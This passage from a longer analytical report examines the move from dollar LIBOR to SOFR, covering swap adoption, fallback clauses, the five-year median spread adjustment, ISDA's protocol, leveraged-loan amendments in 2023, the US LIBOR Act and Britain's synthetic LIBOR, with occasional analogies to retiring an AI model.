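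SOFR First was only a recommendation, so the fast switch suggests that many dealers were already willing to move and mostly lacked an agreed date. In the illustration, if half of all firms move together, each of them gains 7 while those left behind gain 5, so the movers have no reason to go back and the others have a reason to follow. But the dealers also knew that the deadline for new LIBOR contracts was five months away, and the recommendation might have had much less effect without it. SOFR's share of swap risk reached roughly 40%, which matches the threshold in the illustration only by coincidence.

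The dealers' switch helped borrowers too. ARRC had regarded the switch as important to any recommendation of Term SOFR. It recommended the rate the same month, and a number of banks soon began offering Term SOFR loans. New syndicated SOFR lending to companies with weaker credit rose from 6% of the amount of LIBOR lending in October to 17% in November. For companies with stronger credit, it rose from 38% to 53%, but those figures are based on only six loans in October and seven in November, so one large loan could have changed them substantially.

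Supervisors' restrictions on new use of LIBOR took effect in January 2022. SOFR's share of risk traded across all dollar rate derivatives rose from about 25% in December 2021 to about 60% in the last quarter of 2022. For ordinary swaps alone, ARRC's *March 9 Meeting Readout* (2023) reports that SOFR averaged more than 85% of daily risk traded from June 2022 on, and LIBOR less than about 10%. Part of this rise must have come from SOFR First, which had already given dealers a working market. But the restrictions seem the best explanation for the size of the change, because LIBOR was still available every day in 2022.

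Because clearing houses stand between the two sides of each swap, they could convert existing contracts by changing their own rules. Clarus' *What Now for SOFR?* (2022) reports that the major clearing houses converted sterling, yen and Swiss franc contracts this way in December 2021. They began converting dollar contracts only in the second quarter of 2023, according to Clarus' *RFR Adoption Review 2023*.

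The two main clearing houses for dollar swaps, LCH and CME, consulted their users on converting LIBOR swaps shortly before the rate ended. They wanted the converted contracts to have the same structure as new SOFR swaps, because firms might otherwise have had to manage old and new swaps under different conventions.

The adoption indicator is a poor measure of how much the conversions achieved, because it counts new trading and the conversions changed existing contracts. SOFR's share was 65.6% in May 2023, in the middle of the process, and 72.3% by the end of the year. Since the last LIBOR panel had closed in June, most of the rest was probably in contracts tied to the federal funds rate, which had a large market of its own.

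### Did the extra eighteen months weaken the deadline?

The original agreement with the panel banks ran to the end of 2021. In November 2020 IBA announced plans to continue the main dollar settings (overnight and one, three, six and twelve months) until 30 June 2023, and it confirmed that date in March 2021. Two less-used dollar settings still stopped at the end of 2021.

US regulators wanted to let most old contracts mature before LIBOR ended. ARRC estimated that 67% of dollar exposures would mature before June 2023, leaving $74 trillion out of $223 trillion. The 67% overstates the effect of extending LIBOR to June 2023 because it includes contracts that would have matured during 2021 anyway, which ARRC did not count separately.

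The extra time helped most with short-lived derivatives. At the end of 2020, firms held $47 trillion of forward rate agreements, which fix an interest rate for one future period, and $32 trillion of exchange-traded options. Almost none would outlast June 2023. Interest rate swaps would fall only from $81 trillion to $46 trillion by then, and the total of about $1.6 trillion in securities backed by mortgages and other debts would hardly shrink. Those securities were among the hardest contracts to amend, and they needed either workable replacement terms or new legislation.

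The extension arguably rewarded delay, because it gave more time to firms that had ignored the warnings. In 2018 ARRC had estimated that if firms stopped signing LIBOR contracts, more than 80% of the exposures from the end of 2016 would disappear by the end of 2021, leaving less than $40 trillion. Firms kept signing, and ARRC now expected almost twice that amount to remain a year and a half later. Firms could not really have stopped in 2017, before SOFR was published, but most of them could have moved well before 2021.

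Still, I think the evidence favours the extension. Regulators postponed the end date for old contracts but kept the original one for new contracts. A company with a five-year LIBOR loan from 2018 could let it run to maturity in 2023, but a bank could not ordinarily make a new LIBOR loan in 2022.

The new date was also easier to believe than the old one. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Keynote remarks* in March 2021 that more contracts would mature if LIBOR ran even longer. But IBA had made clear that too few banks would submit rates after June 2023 to produce a representative figure. Quarles estimated that 60% of contracts would mature in time, leaving $90 trillion that would not, slightly worse than ARRC's revised estimate.

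SOFR's growth in 2022 is the best evidence that the longer deadline did not lead firms to return to writing new LIBOR contracts. If the regulators had extended LIBOR without restricting new use, firms would probably have kept adding contracts, as they had after Bailey's speech. If the regulators had refused to extend it, LIBOR would have ended while many contracts still had no workable replacement, and the authorities might have had to rescue it at the last minute. A rescue would have done far more than the extension to convince firms that they could ignore deadlines.

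### Who could enforce the dates

These deadlines depended on control over the supply of LIBOR. One company, IBA, produced the rate from the submissions of a panel of twenty banks, and one regulator, the FCA, oversaw it. A firm that disliked the end date could not get the same rate from someone else. Many of the banks also already wanted to leave. The FCA had spent years keeping them on the panel, so it could end LIBOR largely by letting them go. The difficult part was making them stay long enough for everyone else to prepare.

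The deadline for new use of LIBOR depended on supervisors' control over its users. Most of the largest users were banks and dealers, whose supervisors could inspect their contracts and penalise them. The move away from LIBOR was slower where supervisors had less control. In late 2021 ARRC blamed the lag in futures partly on the large role of non-banks. Between August 2020 and January 2021, non-financial companies and foreign banks were still issuing floating-rate bonds tied to LIBOR, while American banks issued very few.

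An AI supplier that retires its own model has the same control over supply, at least if it has never released the model for others to run. It can choose a date and switch the model off. A government that wanted companies to stop using a whole class of models would find this harder, because it would have to deal with many suppliers and with copies that users run themselves. It would also have to reach the users. The insurer in the earlier example has a supervisor that could tell it to stop using a model for new claims, but a software company or repair shop that uses the same model may have no comparable supervisor.

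## How contracts were given a replacement rate

By March 2021, firms knew when LIBOR would end. A contract that ran past that date needed a fallback, a term that sets what the parties use if the benchmark is unavailable. Most LIBOR contracts already had one, but lawyers had drafted it for an interruption of a few days. ISDA and ARRC wrote new fallbacks that would work if LIBOR ended permanently. Adding them to contracts that firms had already signed was harder.

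### What the old contracts provided for

The usual terms differed by product, as ARRC's *Second Report of the Alternative Reference Rates Committee* found in 2018.

| Contract | If LIBOR was missing | If banks gave no quotes | Who had to agree to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and similar derivatives | Average of quotes from large banks | No rule | Both parties |
| Business loans from one lender | Often the same | A base rate well above LIBOR | Lender and borrower |
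| Syndicated loans | Often the same | A base rate well above LIBOR | Borrower and every lender |
| Floating-rate notes (bonds whose interest follows a benchmark) | Average of quotes from large banks | LIBOR's last published value, until the note matures | Every holder |
| Privately issued securities backed by mortgages or other debts | Average of quotes from large banks | Usually LIBOR's last published value | Usually every holder |
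| Adjustable-rate mortgages | A new rate that the holder of the loan chooses | Not relevant | Nobody, for the rate itself |

Swaps were the largest problem. The parties needed at least two quotes to work out an average, and with fewer there was no rule for what either owed the other. Firms were still signing new swaps on the same terms every day.

As a last resort, a business loan could switch to a base rate, but this was expensive for the borrower. The base rate was usually the prime rate, which American banks publish and use as a starting point for pricing business loans, or something close to it. At the time of ARRC's report, prime was 4.5% and three-month LIBOR was about 2%. With the same margin, the company with the $10 million loan would have paid about $250,000 a year more. ARRC (2020) later put the average difference at three percentage points. Loan agreements also commonly defined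 the base rate as the highest of three figures, one of which was LIBOR plus one percentage point. The FSB noted that many fallbacks across the wider market were unsuitable, some because they also relied on LIBOR.

Floating-rate notes would have become fixed-rate notes, paying interest based on LIBOR's last value. If that value was 5.5%, a note set at one percentage point over LIBOR would have paid 6.5% until it matured, whatever happened to other interest rates. ARRC found notes with seventy years or more left to run. Some investors, including money market funds, are not allowed to hold long-term fixed-rate debt, so they would have had to sell at the same time and at a loss.

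Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) buy company loans and sell securities backed by them. Under the old terms, their loans would have moved to the prime rate while the rate on the securities stayed fixed at the last LIBOR, so the interest CLOs received would no longer have matched the interest they paid.

Mortgages seemed easier to move to a new rate, because the lender, or whoever had bought the loan, could choose one. But the usual terms did not provide for changing the margin, the fixed amount added to the benchmark. If the new rate was higher than LIBOR, the household would pay more unless the holder chose to cut the margin. Fannie Mae had replaced minor benchmarks twice before. In one case the new rate was slightly higher, and a firm that collected the payments bought the affected loans out of their securities and rewrote them so that no household lost money. That would hardly have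 been practical for the $1.2 trillion of mortgages then tied to dollar LIBOR.

### Why these terms could not cope with a permanent end

The old terms made sense for a short outage. If a computer failure stops LIBOR on a Tuesday, large banks still know roughly what they would pay to borrow and can give a quote. Monday's rate is also a good guess at Tuesday's.

Neither fallback would have worked for long once LIBOR ended permanently. Banks were leaving LIBOR's panels because they did not want to keep estimating the cost of loans they rarely took out, and they had even less reason to give such estimates to thousands of private parties on request. *Understanding IBOR Benchmark Fallbacks*, a guide that the consultancy Brattle prepared with ISDA, points out that even if a few banks had agreed, their quotes might have differed widely. The last published rate was a reasonable substitute for a day,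 but it would have become arbitrary within months.

Firms could in principle have amended the contracts. In a syndicated loan, a majority of lenders can change most terms, but changing the interest rate usually requires all of them to agree. This rule prevents the other lenders from cutting a small lender's income without its consent, but it also gives every lender a veto. If each of 50 lenders independently has a 98% chance of agreeing to a sensible amendment, the chance that all 50 agree is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 200 lenders, it is under 2%.

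Noteholders were in a worse position than lenders because issuers often could not find them all. An issuer could offer to buy back its notes and sell new ones, but some banks counted notes they had issued towards the capital regulators require, so buying them back could have left a bank short of capital.

In 2018 ARRC expected that most of these contracts would not need a replacement rate, because roughly 80% of business loans and 84% of floating-rate notes would mature before the end of 2021. Contracts that would not mature in time and that nobody could amend became known as "tough legacy" and eventually needed legislation. For the rest, the task was to write a better fallback and get people to adopt it.

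### Triggers and an ordered list

The new terms had to specify when a contract would leave LIBOR, what rate it would use instead, and how to compensate for the difference between the two rates. ARRC's 2020 terms for syndicated loans, for example, specify all three in detail.

Three kinds of public announcement could set off the change:

- LIBOR's administrator announces that it has stopped or will stop publishing the rate for good, and nobody else will take over.
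- The administrator's regulator, the Federal Reserve, or a court or official handling the administrator's insolvency announces the same thing.
- The regulator announces that LIBOR no longer represents the market it is supposed to measure.

All of these triggers were public statements by named bodies, so a lender and a borrower could not easily disagree about whether one had happened. The last kind covered the case where most banks left a panel but someone kept publishing a number under LIBOR's name. ISDA held separate consultations on this trigger in 2019 and 2020 before adding it to the terms for derivatives.

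Once a trigger had occurred and LIBOR had reached its end date, the bank that administered the loan for the other lenders, called the agent, would go down a list and take the first rate available:

1. Term SOFR plus a spread adjustment.
2. Daily simple SOFR, an average of overnight rates without compounding, plus a spread adjustment.
3. A rate and an adjustment that the agent and the borrower choose, taking account of official recommendations and market practice.

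Term SOFR did not exist when ARRC put it first on the list of replacement rates. Lenders could still name it in contracts, because a loan would move to the second rate on the list if Term SOFR never appeared. ARRC had earlier put compounded SOFR second, but changed it to the simple average because lenders' systems could already handle that, according to LSTA (2020). The two rates barely differ. In the earlier example, where SOFR is 3% for half the quarter and 4% for the other half, the simple average is 3.5% and the compounded rate is about 3.515%, a difference of less than $400 in the quarter's interest on a $10 million loan.

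The first two rates on the list took effect without anyone's consent. If a loan reached the third, the lenders had five business days to object, and only a majority could stop the change. Under the old rule, a lender could block a change by failing to reply, but this was no longer possible. The agent could also make technical changes on its own, such as to payment dates or the timing of notices. In practice, according to JD Supra, agents and borrowers still usually had to sign a short amendment covering such details.

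An "early opt-in" let the agent and the borrower move a loan to SOFR before LIBOR ended if at least five other syndicated loans already used SOFR and a majority of lenders did not object.

The replacement terms for loans and derivatives did not quite match. A loan would normally move to Term SOFR, which the borrower knows at the start of the quarter, while a swap under ISDA's terms would move to SOFR compounded over the quarter. If Term SOFR had been 3.4% at the start of the quarter in the example, the loan would have used 3.4% and the swap 3.515%. On $10 million, the difference is about $2,900 for the quarter, and either rate could be the higher one. This is the risk described at the start, that the benchmarks in a loan and its hedge are changed in different ways. A company that wanted an exact match had to arrange one separately.

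### The spread adjustment

LIBOR was normally higher than SOFR, so switching a contract from LIBOR to SOFR without an adjustment would have transferred money from the party receiving interest to the party paying it.

ISDA's solution was to look at how far apart the two rates had usually been. For each day in a five-year period, take LIBOR for a given maturity and subtract SOFR compounded over the matching period. Then take the median, the middle value when all the daily gaps are in order of size:

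spread adjustment = median of (LIBOR − compounded SOFR) over five years

A median gives little weight to crises. Suppose five observed gaps are 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 1.50 percentage points, the last from a week of panic. The median is 0.25, while the average is 0.48, which is higher than four of the five gaps.

About 61% of respondents to an ISDA consultation preferred the five-year median. ISDA (2019) also reported that majorities opposed phasing in the adjustment, leaving out extreme values and leaving out days when the gap was negative. Extreme values barely affect a median, and each exclusion would have given firms something else to argue about.

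The adjustments became permanent on 5 March 2021, when LIBOR's end dates were announced. ISDA (2021) confirmed that the announcement counted as a trigger for all 35 LIBOR settings. ARRC (2021) confirmed that it also counted under the committee's terms for dollar loans, notes and securitisations. The contracts stayed on LIBOR until the end date for their currency, so dollar borrowers knew more than two years ahead what would be added to SOFR.

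Kramer Levin's *The End of LIBOR* gives the dollar figures that Bloomberg calculated. The last column shows what each figure is worth on the $10 million loan.

| LIBOR maturity | Spread adjustment | Value per year on $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 0.00644% | $644 |
| One month | 0.11448% | $11,448 |
| Three months | 0.26161% | $26,161 |
| Six months | 0.42826% | $42,826 |
| Twelve months | 0.71513% | $71,513 |

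The adjustment is larger for longer maturities because a bank is more likely to run into trouble over a year than overnight. Congress later copied these five figures into the *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022).

The dollar LIBOR settings for one week and two months stopped before the others, but swaps that used them did not move to SOFR until the other dollar settings ended in June 2023. Until then, the parties estimated the missing rate from the rates for the next shorter and next longer periods. If one-month LIBOR was 4.0% and three-month LIBOR was 4.4%, they would estimate two-month LIBOR at about 4.2%.

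Now take the company with a $10 million loan at three-month LIBOR plus two points, and suppose that Term SOFR is 5% when LIBOR ends. With the adjustment, the new rate is:

5% + 0.26161% + 2% = 7.26161%

The company pays $726,161 a year, or about $181,500 a quarter. Without the adjustment it would pay 7%, or $700,000 a year, and the lender would lose $26,161 a year for as long as the loan lasted. On $1 trillion of loans, lenders would lose $2.6 billion a year.

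The replacement rate could still be higher or lower than LIBOR on any particular day. *Decomposing LIBOR in Transition* (2022), a study of futures prices, describes the gap between LIBOR and SOFR as fairly low in the most recent period it covers. If the true gap had been 0.10 percentage points when the loan switched, the company would have paid about $16,000 a year more than under LIBOR. In a banking crisis, the lender would have lost money instead, because LIBOR would have risen while the adjustment would have stayed the same.

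Using the gap on the final day would have made the switch smoother. But it would have made the value of contracts depend for years on a single day's LIBOR, and given the banks that submitted LIBOR one more reason to distort that day's rate. A median over a long period was fairer to both sides at the time of drafting, when nobody knew which side it would favour. By 2023, borrowers could see that the gap had been small, and those who could still negotiate did so.

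### One signature for many contracts

ISDA had an advantage over the loan market because most derivatives already used its standard definitions. On 23 October 2020 it released a supplement that added the new fallback to these definitions. The supplement took effect on 25 January 2021, and any swap that used the definitions from then on included the fallback automatically. Clearing houses applied the same fallback to all the old swaps they held.

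That left old swaps between two firms with no clearing house. ISDA wrote a protocol for these swaps, a standard amendment that any firm could sign once. Signing it changed all of a firm's covered contracts with every other firm that had also signed. If 100 firms all trade with each other, amending each relationship separately would take 4,950 agreements, while a protocol takes 100 signatures.

Signing was voluntary, and a contract changed only if both parties had signed (ISDA 2020). Signing therefore became more valuable as others signed, much as SOFR became more valuable as others used it. ISDA dealt with this partly by giving firms two weeks to sign in private before the launch. According to LexBlog, 257 firms and other entities in 14 jurisdictions had committed by the launch, so those who came later could join a group that already existed.

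Most of the others waited for the deadline. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2021), wrote in *Countdown to New Fallbacks* that more than 5,900 entities had signed by 14 January 2021, and urged the rest to act in the less than two weeks that remained. By 25 January the number had doubled to more than 12,000, in nearly 80 jurisdictions, according to DerivSource. The protocol stayed open afterwards, and Brattle's regional totals add up to 16,219 signatories by January 2024, almost three-quarters of them in the United States.

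These figures count signatories, not contracts, and a signatory might be a global bank or a small fund, so they cannot show what share of old swaps the protocol amended. But ARRC credited the protocol's wide adoption, along with the new loan terms and legislation, for the lack of serious disruption when LIBOR ended.

ISDA did not intend the fallback to be the main way for firms to move contracts off LIBOR. Brattle's guide recommends that firms amend or close their contracts before the end date, because they could then choose terms that suited their positions. The protocol mattered most for firms that did neither.

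### Why ARRC gave up on negotiated fallbacks for loans

Lenders had no equivalent of the protocol because loan agreements were not standardised the way swaps were. After Bailey's 2017 speech, they began adding terms that made it easier to choose a new rate later. ARRC recognised this practice in April 2019, when it published two sets of terms for syndicated loans. Under the "amendment approach", the parties agreed on a simplified procedure for choosing a successor rate and adjustment later. Under the "hardwired approach", they named both in advance.

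Almost everyone chose the amendment approach. This was reasonable in 2019 because Term SOFR did not exist, ISDA had not settled the spread adjustment, and few lenders wanted to promise a rate that their systems could not yet calculate. Many of those who preferred this approach told ARRC that they expected to need hardwired terms eventually.

In June 2020 ARRC withdrew its support for the amendment approach, partly because of the workload. If thousands of loans still used LIBOR when it ended, lenders and borrowers might not manage to negotiate them all in time. ARRC also expected the terms to depend on which side had the stronger bargaining position at the time. When lenders were competing for business, a borrower could refuse to pay any spread adjustment, and lenders who disagreed might still have to accept the lower rate. When credit was scarce, lenders could block a fair proposal and leave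 the borrower on the much higher base rate. With a hardwired fallback, neither side could use the change of benchmark to improve its deal.

ARRC asked lenders to use hardwired terms in new business loans by the end of September 2020. The advice came too late for loans already signed. Legacy loans that relied on some form of amendment still made up about 56% of the total in 2023, according to figures from the research firm Covenant Review cited in Lowenstein Sandler's *The Measured Migration Away From LIBOR*.

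### What happened to the loans in 2023

The market for leveraged loans, which are syndicated loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, tested ARRC's prediction. In early February 2023, less than five months before the last panel closed, about three-quarters of this $1.4 trillion market had not yet moved to SOFR. Bloomberg Law's *Scuffle in US Leveraged Loan Market Slows Down Libor Transition* (2023) reports that lenders had just rejected a string of amendments in a dispute over the spread adjustment.

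Only hardwired terms guaranteed the adjustments from the formula. Most of the fallback amendments that borrowers and lenders negotiated in February used 0.10 points instead, according to LSTA (2023). That saved a borrower at three-month LIBOR about 0.16 points, or $1.6 million a year on a $1 billion loan. LSTA, whose members include both lenders and the banks that arrange loans, took the compromise as a sign that negotiation was working. But two companies with the same LIBOR loan could now pay different rates depending on how well they bargained, which ARRC had warned about.

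LSTA's *LIBOR Transition* (2023) shows that more amendments used the formula's figures by April and May. The approaching deadline may have helped lenders, because a borrower that failed to reach an agreement risked falling back to the base rate.

CLOs had particular reason to resist a low adjustment on their loans. LSTA found that nearly all the securities they had sold moved to SOFR plus 0.26 percentage points. A CLO that accepted 0.10 points on its loans would have received 0.16 points less than it needed to match that adjustment, costing it about $160,000 a year for each $100 million. Negotiation had reintroduced a mismatch, though a far smaller one than the old terms would have caused.

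At the end of May, 44% of the loans were paying SOFR and 50% were still paying LIBOR, according to JP Morgan figures in Creditflux's *Loan Market Says Goodbye to Libor in Legacy Contracts*. The 44% figure understates how many had switched, because a company that fixed its interest for three months on 31 May and amended its loan on 1 June would keep paying LIBOR until the end of August. Allowing for this, LSTA's Meredith Coffey thought nearer 60% had switched. ARRC's *Minutes for the June 22, 2023 Meeting* (2023) gives a lower figure from LSTA, around 40%.

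More than a third of the loans still on LIBOR had hardwired terms and would switch without a negotiation. About 8% had no real provision for a successor rate (LSTA, 2023). Most of the others needed an amendment within weeks. The research service LevFin Insights tracked 84 such amendments in May. Its first count for June was 207, and a later count was nearly 300, about half of all the amendments it recorded between late 2021 and September 2023.

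The rush ARRC had feared did come, but lenders and borrowers got through it. LSTA reported that 76% of the loans in JP Morgan's index were paying SOFR by the end of August. More than $30 billion of loans had ended up on synthetic LIBOR, the temporary rate for contracts that had not moved. ARRC's *November 8 Meeting Readout* (2023) records LSTA's statement that the change was complete for leveraged loans and CLOs.

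This outcome weakens the argument that negotiated fallbacks were unworkable, though it took a firm end date and a large amount of legal work in a single month. Hardwired loans mostly avoided the bargaining, which seems the stronger reason to prefer them.

Even a loan that switched smoothly could cause problems later. Some agents sent lenders notices that combined SOFR and the spread adjustment into one figure. Software that read the notices recorded the wrong benchmark, and staff at some funds had to separate SOFR from the adjustment by hand every month.

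### Planning for the end of SOFR

ARRC asked firms to put fallbacks into SOFR contracts too, so that no one would have to repeat the process. Under ISDA's terms, if SOFR ends, a swap moves to whatever replacement the Federal Reserve or its committee recommends. If neither recommends one, the swap moves to the overnight bank funding rate, which was the second choice in ARRC's original search, and if that is unavailable, to the Fed's target rate. These two rates move so closely with SOFR that ARRC saw no need for a spread adjustment.

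For contracts that use forward-looking rates such as Term SOFR, the FSB also cautioned firms not to make a lender's discretion the first fallback. It cautioned them not to name a central bank to choose a successor rate unless the central bank has agreed to do so.

### Why a formula was enough

A fixed adjustment could work because LIBOR and SOFR were both percentages that people used in the same calculation. Anyone could measure the daily difference between them over five years and add the typical difference to SOFR. The result was slightly wrong most of the time, but a lender mainly cares about its total income over the life of a loan, and a small overpayment in one quarter can make up for an underpayment in another.

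The insurer could copy much of the rest for its claims model. It could agree in advance on which announcement by the supplier would trigger a change and which models to try, in order. But it would have no equivalent of the 0.26161% adjustment. Suppose the second model's repair estimates are on average 4% lower than the first's. Raising them all by about 4% would bring the insurer's total payments back to where they were, but a driver whose estimate was 30% too low would still be badly underpaid. Nor would raising the estimates help a driver whose claim the second model recommends refusing when the first would have approved it.

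## Laws and a synthetic rate for contracts that could not be amended

Contracts that nobody could realistically amend, known as tough legacy contracts, still needed a replacement rate. The United States changed these contracts by law, and Britain required LIBOR's administrator to publish a synthetic rate under the old name.

### Which contracts were stuck

*Paper on the identification of Tough Legacy issues* (2020), by the Working Group on Sterling Risk-Free Reference Rates, examined what a contract's own fallback would lead to, how practical it was to amend the contract, and whether it was linked to another contract that could not be amended. These links mattered because if a bond could not be amended, a swap that hedged it was stuck too, even if both parties to the swap were willing to sign ISDA's protocol.

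The group also found problems other than the vetoes described earlier. In some securitisations, the company that had set up the deal was insolvent or no longer existed, so nobody was left to organise a vote or pay for it. Many small English business loans had no fallback, and their borrowers had paid little attention to LIBOR. Amending a British mortgage could legally create a new one, and some firms holding old mortgages had no permission to make new ones. Many firms had no way to find the ordinary commercial contracts that mentioned LIBOR.

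The Congressional Research Service's *The LIBOR Transition* (2022) described the value of assets without robust fallbacks as unknown. It estimated that derivatives with a notional value of $68 trillion, $3 trillion of loans and $0.3 trillion of bonds would mature after June 2023, but many of those contracts had workable fallback terms. Treasury & Risk's *House Passes Measure for Orderly Transition of Debt Away from LIBOR* (2022) gives a figure of $16 trillion for deals outside New York that a federal law would protect, but this also seems to count contracts that might outlast LIBOR, whether or not they had a good fallback.

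### From a committee's draft to an Act of Congress

In 2020 ARRC used its existing fallback terms as a template for a proposed New York law. New York enacted a version in April 2021 for contracts governed by New York law. According to ARRC, Alabama and Tennessee also adopted the template, and several other states were considering it when Congress took up the matter.

Separate state laws would have left gaps, and two borrowers with identical loans might have ended up on different rates. The American Bankers Association and other trade groups told Congress that a federal law would treat all affected contracts alike and prevent "otherwise inevitable litigation costs and gridlock", ABA Banking Journal reported. The House passed a bill in December 2021, and the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act became law on 15 March 2022. It overrides state law on the choice of a replacement rate, so it displaced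 New York's statute more than a year before the last dollar panel closed.

The Act covers contracts under US law that use overnight, one-, three-, six- or twelve-month dollar LIBOR. Hunton's *LIBOR's Last Leg* quotes the Act's definition of a contract, which includes mortgages, leases, company shares and partnership documents. The parties can agree in writing to opt out of the Act.

### What the Act does to a contract

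The Act took effect on contracts on 3 July 2023, the first London banking day after the panel closed. The rules, in the U.S. Code's *LIBOR contracts* section, work in this order:

1. Any fallback that relies on a LIBOR value, or that requires someone to ask banks for quotes, is void.
2. If the remaining terms name a specific replacement, such as the prime rate, the contract uses it and the Act leaves the contract alone.
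3. If the remaining terms give someone the right to choose a rate, that person may choose the official one or another. If the person misses the deadline, the official rate applies.
4. If no usable term remains, the official rate applies automatically.

The fixed spread adjustment and any technical changes needed to calculate payments apply wherever the official rate does, and nobody has to consent to them.

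A $10 million floating-rate note might pay one percentage point over three-month LIBOR. Its fallbacks are the usual ones: bank quotes, then the last published LIBOR. The Act voids both. Because nobody has the right to choose a replacement, the note moves to the official rate and keeps paying a floating rate instead of becoming fixed at the last published LIBOR.

Congress left the choice of the official rate to the Federal Reserve, whose December 2022 rule set different versions of SOFR for different types of contracts. Derivatives moved to the compounded rate in ISDA's fallback, and most notes and business loans moved to Term SOFR. Contracts involving government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae were a separate category.

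Households got a gentler version of the spread adjustment. If LIBOR was only 0.10 percentage points above SOFR on the last day, adding the full 0.26161 points at once would have cost a household with a $300,000 loan about $485 a year more. For consumer loans, the Act therefore moves the adjustment in a straight line over the first year:

adjustment on day t = g + (s − g) × t / 365

Here g is the actual gap just before the switch and s is the fixed adjustment. With the figures above, the household would pay an adjustment of about 0.18 points halfway through the year. Respondents to ISDA's consultation had rejected a phase-in for derivatives, but a household cannot hedge a sudden change in its mortgage rate as a dealer can.

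### Who could choose, and why most would choose the official rate

The Act calls someone with the right to pick a new rate a "determining person". For many mortgages, this was whoever held the loan. The determining person had to choose by 3 July 2023 at the latest, but the right to choose often arose only once LIBOR became unavailable, which might not have been until that date.

The Fed solved this by changing the definition of a determining person to include someone whose right to choose a replacement rate has not yet arisen or depends on a future event, according to Mayer Brown's *Fed Adopts Final Rule Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022). That person could therefore choose early. The choice of the official rate is irrevocable, and the Fed decided not to require the person to notify anyone else.

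A lender with this discretion also risked a lawsuit, because any rate it picked would cost somebody money and borrowers could accuse it of choosing for its own benefit. The Act bars claims for damages over the choice of rate against anyone who uses the official one. It also declares the official rate a "commercially substantial equivalent" to LIBOR, so a party can't end the contract or refuse to pay because of the switch. The protection does not cover ordinary mistakes, such as charging a borrower the wrong amount.

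A person who chose a different rate got no such protection, although the Act also says that this is no reason to treat the choice as suspect. This gave lenders a strong incentive to pick the official rate without requiring it. The effect on uniformity was probably large, since the automatic rule applied to everyone who did nothing.

### Keeping the name and changing the contents

The British taskforce wanted a law like ARRC's, but it doubted that enough countries could pass one in time. English law governs contracts in every LIBOR currency, and British firms had more exposure to dollar LIBOR than to sterling LIBOR. The taskforce therefore suggested working at the same time on a "synthetic" LIBOR, which would let old contracts continue with their terms unchanged.

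Britain took that course through the Financial Services Act 2021, whose amendments gave the FCA powers over a benchmark that had lost its panel. The FCA could compel IBA, the administrator, to keep publishing a LIBOR setting and to use a formula the FCA chose. It could also ban regulated firms from using the setting and then make exceptions for old contracts.

The formula for dollars comes from the FCA's *Decisions on US dollar LIBOR* (2023):

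synthetic LIBOR = Term SOFR + fixed spread adjustment

The Fed's rule used the same sum for most notes and business loans, so an English note and an American one that had both used LIBOR would normally pay the same. Bloomberg and Refinitiv showed the synthetic rate on the same screens as before, so a borrower's software could keep reading LIBOR from there.

The FCA regarded the synthetic rate as a fair approximation of what LIBOR would have been, but called it "unrepresentative" because it did not draw on any bank's borrowing costs. From 1 July 2023, regulated firms could not use synthetic dollar LIBOR in any new contract, and earlier exceptions, such as the one for reducing old risks, no longer applied. Old contracts could still use it, except for derivatives held at clearing houses, which had their own conversion.

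| Synthetic settings | First used | End |
|---|---|---|
| Yen: one, three and six months | Start of 2022 | End of 2022 |
| Sterling: one and six months | Start of 2022 | End of March 2023 |
| Sterling: three months | Start of 2022 | End of March 2024 |
| Dollar: one, three and six months | July 2023 | 30 September 2024 |

The FCA at first assumed that the dollar settings could stop in June 2023 without a synthetic version. Firms persuaded it that a fairly small but significant group of contracts, mostly outside the United States, needed more time. Of 42 responses to its later consultation, 38 supported the synthetic rate and only one expressed real reservations.

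The end date was more contentious. Five respondents thought September 2024 was much too early, and one of them asked for at least two years, plus three more for the hardest contracts. About a quarter of all respondents wanted the FCA not to commit to a date yet. The FCA kept the date, reasoning that an orderly end did not require every contract to have moved. A month before the end, its *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024) confirmed that it would not compel IBA to continue publication.

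### A permanent repair and a temporary one

The American method fixed the contract permanently. A note that the Act moved to Term SOFR no longer needed LIBOR in any form. But Congress could only do this for contracts under US law, so the Act did not help holders of dollar bonds under English law.

Synthetic LIBOR reached much further, because it applied to any contract that referred to the published rate. This made it useful in countries that had passed no law of their own. Regulators from Guatemala, Peru and Hong Kong were among those who answered the FCA's consultation, and some respondents worried about emerging markets where few firms had prepared. But synthetic LIBOR left the old terms unchanged, so when it stopped, an unamended bond had the same gap it would have had in 2023.

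The two measures could also interfere with each other. Some contracts had workable fallbacks that took effect only if LIBOR stopped. Because a rate called LIBOR was still being published, those contracts might stay on synthetic LIBOR until September 2024 instead of moving to the replacement the parties had agreed. The FCA accepted this drawback in order to help contracts that had no workable fallback. It saw no direct legal conflict with the American Act, because US contracts without workable fallbacks had already moved to SOFR.

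The UK's Financial Conduct Authority chose not to ban the use of synthetic LIBOR specifically in US contracts. Its powers depended on the type of contract and on whether a party was a regulated firm, and many parties to US contracts were not regulated firms. A ban would have forced firms to work out whether it applied to them, and might have caused the disputes that the synthetic rate was meant to avoid.

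### Objections to intervening

Both measures interfered with private contracts. A buyer of the floating-rate note above could object that its terms clearly provided for a fixed rate if LIBOR ended. Suppose the last LIBOR was 5.5% and Term SOFR later fell to 3.5%. Under the original terms, the note would pay 6.5%, or $650,000 a year. Under the Act, it pays 4.76161%, or about $476,000. Congress has in effect moved about $174,000 a year from the holder to the issuer. If rates had risen instead, the issuer would have lost money.

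The reply is that neither side had bargained for that gain. The old terms were meant for a short interruption, and both parties had agreed to a floating rate. Keeping those terms would also have imposed gains and losses, which would have depended on LIBOR's level on its last day. This argument seems convincing for notes whose rate would have frozen at the last LIBOR. It is weaker for an investor who bought such a note cheaply after 2017 because of its fallback, though Congress probably owed little to someone betting on a drafting mistake.

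The Act also limited its interference with contracts by deferring to terms that were workable. But a later lawsuit showed that a workable term could still produce a result that one side never expected.

Synthetic LIBOR raised the concern about delay more sharply. Four supportive respondents warned that it might slow the move to new rates, because a firm that did nothing would get an acceptable rate for another fifteen months. The FCA answered that it would not continue the rate "simply for the convenience" of firms that could have moved. It also thought an early and definite end date would keep pressure on firms to move.

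Evidence from American loans suggests that the temptation was modest. At the end of August 2023, about $30 billion of leveraged loans used synthetic LIBOR, only about 2% of the market. That figure is weak evidence about bonds outside the United States, where the main obstacle was getting consent from many scattered holders.

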